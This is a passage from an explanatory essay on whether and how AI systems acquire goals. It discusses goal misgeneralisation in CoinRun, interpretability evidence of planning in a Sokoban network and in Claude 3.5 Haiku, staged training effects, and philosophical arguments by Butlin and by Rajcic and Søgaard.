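This remedy requires programmers to anticipate which features might stop occurring together. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to focus training on the levels where they do. An agent's regret on a level is the reward it could have earned there minus the reward it did earn. Ordinary training aims for a high average reward, so if one level in 10,000 has its coin in an odd place, an agent that ignores that coin scores almost as well. Training to keep the largest regret small penalises that failure however rare the level is. The paper shows in theory that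 this prevents goal misgeneralisation even when training only approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always achieve the smallest possible regret.

Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary algorithm owned by the company where two of them worked. It compared the training levels with new, unrewarded ones and produced two candidate goals, reaching the end and getting the coin. A person then looked at a picture typical of each goal and picked the right one. After further practice on levels with randomly placed coins, the program got the coin 71.70% of the time. When it pursued both goals equally, with no help from a person, it succeeded 65.42% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues say this solves the CoinRun problem, but that overstates the result somewhat,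 since the program still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method does separate the two parts of adopting a goal, because the program generated the candidates while a person supplied the standard for choosing between them.

### Plans inside networks

Evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed a network that plays the game well and does better with extra time to compute. They gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, so its success might have come from many learned habits rather than planning.

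In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside such a network. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They began by training simple classifiers to read two facts about each square of the board from the network's activity. One was the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the other was the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than others that saw only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves. Together, the predictions for all the squares often formed a path from each box to a marked square.

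These paths changed while the network was computing. In one example, the network began with an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended a path forwards from a box or backwards from a marked square, and it worked on several boxes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search from both ends at the same time. By altering the activity that represented a plan, they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one.

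Unlike most of the recordings from rats, this experiment shows that a represented plan affects behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is less direct, consisting mainly of examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one. The network often seems to repair a single plan, so it need not hold several complete plans and pick the best. It treats marked squares as places for boxes to go because training rewarded it for putting them there, but the study does not identify a separate standard inside the network that scores each plan.

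In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a smaller-scale kind of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model produces text a piece at a time, but before it wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it instead wrote a line ending in "habit".

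The model had at least two candidate words available before it chose, and removing the chosen word led it to use the other. A test of this sort would settle whether the human replay described earlier contributes to choosing. The chosen word also affected how the model built the line leading up to it, so the word was a projected goal, though only for the length of a line, and the request for a rhyme came from a person. The experiment is less informative about how the model evaluated the two words. Both rhyme with "grab it", and the model may have chosen "rabbit" because it fits better with the carrot in the first line or because it was the more familiar continuation.

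### What remains from earlier training

Developers usually train modern systems in several stages, with different rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier stages affect what an agent later pursues. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

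The agents chose fairly consistently between two strange objects, although their training had never required them to make such a choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent's preference depended on the difference between the two objects' scores. If one object scores a point higher, for instance, the agent should choose it about 73% of the time. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

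After the second stage, an agent was still attracted to what it had learned to pursue in the first, even when the two objects had nothing in common. If the objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has learned to pursue crosses learns relatively little about blackness when its next object is a black cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned that a noise predicts a shock learns little about a light later added to the noise. Brown and Young drew on psychological models of associative learning to develop a method for predicting the agents' preferences from their training.

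Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. So there seems to be no general rule about which feature a network will pick up, and the particular shapes, colours and network designs probably all matter.

Brown and Young's scores measure the agents' choices, not the process that produced them. An agent could move towards crosses without representing a cross in advance, as Okasha's plankton follow light. Still, the results help explain how agents that end up with the same reward come to have different goals. Agents that trained last on the same object could have different preferences because they had first trained on different objects. The same could be true of two people who now do the same job, if one first learned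 to work for praise and the other for money.

### Programs that set their own goals

Some programs propose goals for themselves and then decide which to pursue. In 2017, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues described one way to do this, a game between two versions of an agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice does something, such as moving to another room and switching off a light, and Bob then has to repeat it or undo it. Alice's reward increases with the extra time Bob takes. If she needs 5 steps and he needs 20, the difference is 15, and if he is as quick as she is, she gets nothing. She therefore does best with tasks that are easy for her but hard for him, and she has to find new ones as he gets better.

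Carlos Florensa, David Held and colleagues (2018) used a network to generate goals and trained it to produce more of those that the agent reached sometimes but not always, for instance between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent's success rate therefore determined which goals were selected. Like a person who chooses by learning progress, the agent can rank goals without wanting any of them beforehand. But the programmers decided that moderately difficult goals were worth practising.

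The planning agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) propose intermediate targets, some of which they may be unable to reach. A separate component estimates how feasible each target is and can reject it. The paper points out that this requires the agent to predict what it can do. The targets are instrumental goals, and the task's reward determines which are worth reaching.

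Language models can generate goals in words. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced Voyager, a program that plays the building game Minecraft. Voyager gives a language model the player's inventory and location, and the model generates the next task, such as making a better pickaxe. These tasks draw on what people have written about the game, much as a person's ideas about possible careers draw on their culture. But the programmers set the overall aim by instructing the model to discover as many different things as possible.

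In all these systems, the programmers ended the regress of standards by writing the standard for choosing goals. The network that ran past the coin, however, acquired a tendency to run right that nobody wanted. It got this tendency from its training without choosing it, as an animal acquires a taste.

### Whether these systems have goals

In "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (*Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, 2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a reason to take talk of goals in such systems literally. Like Garson, he starts from the idea that a history of selection or learning can give something a purpose. He then asks what kind of history would give goals to a whole system.

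He compares two kinds of training. AlexNet, a 2012 network, learned to label pictures. After each picture, its training program supplied the correct label and adjusted the network accordingly. The network's answer did not affect which picture came next. When a network learns to play a video game from the score, each move affects what it will see and what it can do afterwards. It may have to learn a move that earns nothing now but leads to a high score later.

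For Butlin, an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to how they contribute to later results. The game-player meets this condition and AlexNet does not. A copy of the game-player that learned only by imitating its moves would not qualify either, even if it behaved identically. Butlin accepts this because he thinks agency depends on how a system came to act as it does.

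Butlin also denies that planning is sufficient for agency. A program that works out the best route from a map supplied by its programmer has not learned anything, so he doesn't count it as an agent. This would exclude Winfield's robots, although they predict the results of their actions and choose accordingly. That result is strange if we want to know what guides a robot's next move. In the sense used here, the robots have projected goals, because they represent a safe outcome and act to bring it about. The two views need not conflict, because Butlin is explaining why a system's behaviour can count as succeeding or failing by a standard of its own, and he says that he is not describing what it is for someone to have a goal in mind.

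On Butlin's account, the CoinRun network's goal comes from the reward that shaped it, so the network fails when it runs past the coin. If we instead infer its goal from its behaviour, the goal is to get to the right, and the network succeeds. Both descriptions can be correct, just as the purpose of Dennett's robot can be to protect its owner even if the robot wants something else.

In 2022 Butlin did not count language models as agents if they had learned only to predict the next word, because their predictions did not affect what they were shown next during training. He allowed that further training, or a way of evaluating future states of a conversation, could change this. Many models are now trained by reinforcement learning on longer tasks, where an early step affects what they can do later, so his condition no longer excludes all language models.

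Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no one can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. One method they criticise measures how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is trying to achieve a certain outcome. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want the cheese now, or want to stop another mouse from getting it. Each description fits the run, and we could always add another detail. The method also becomes extremely hard to apply when two mice respond to each other, because each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

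The other method looks for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different systems, or even the same system at different times, could pursue the same goal by different internal means. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese even if it only recognises something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. Another program identified each network's task from its weights no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in planners, because the tasks were to sort points into two groups, which did not involve pursuing anything, and the program was given only the weights, not the activity they produced. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, read plans from a network's activity and changed its behaviour by altering those plans. Rajcic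 and Søgaard acknowledge that their result may also reflect the limits of the programs they used.

Their point about the mouse is harder to answer. No finite set of observations can distinguish every description of a goal from every other, for Dickinson's rats or for a network. But that doesn't leave the choice between any two descriptions up to the observer. Someone who thinks the CoinRun network wants the coin will expect it to turn back after running past the coin, while someone who thinks it is heading for the wall will expect it to stop there. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and opened the wall, the network kept running, contrary to both predictions.
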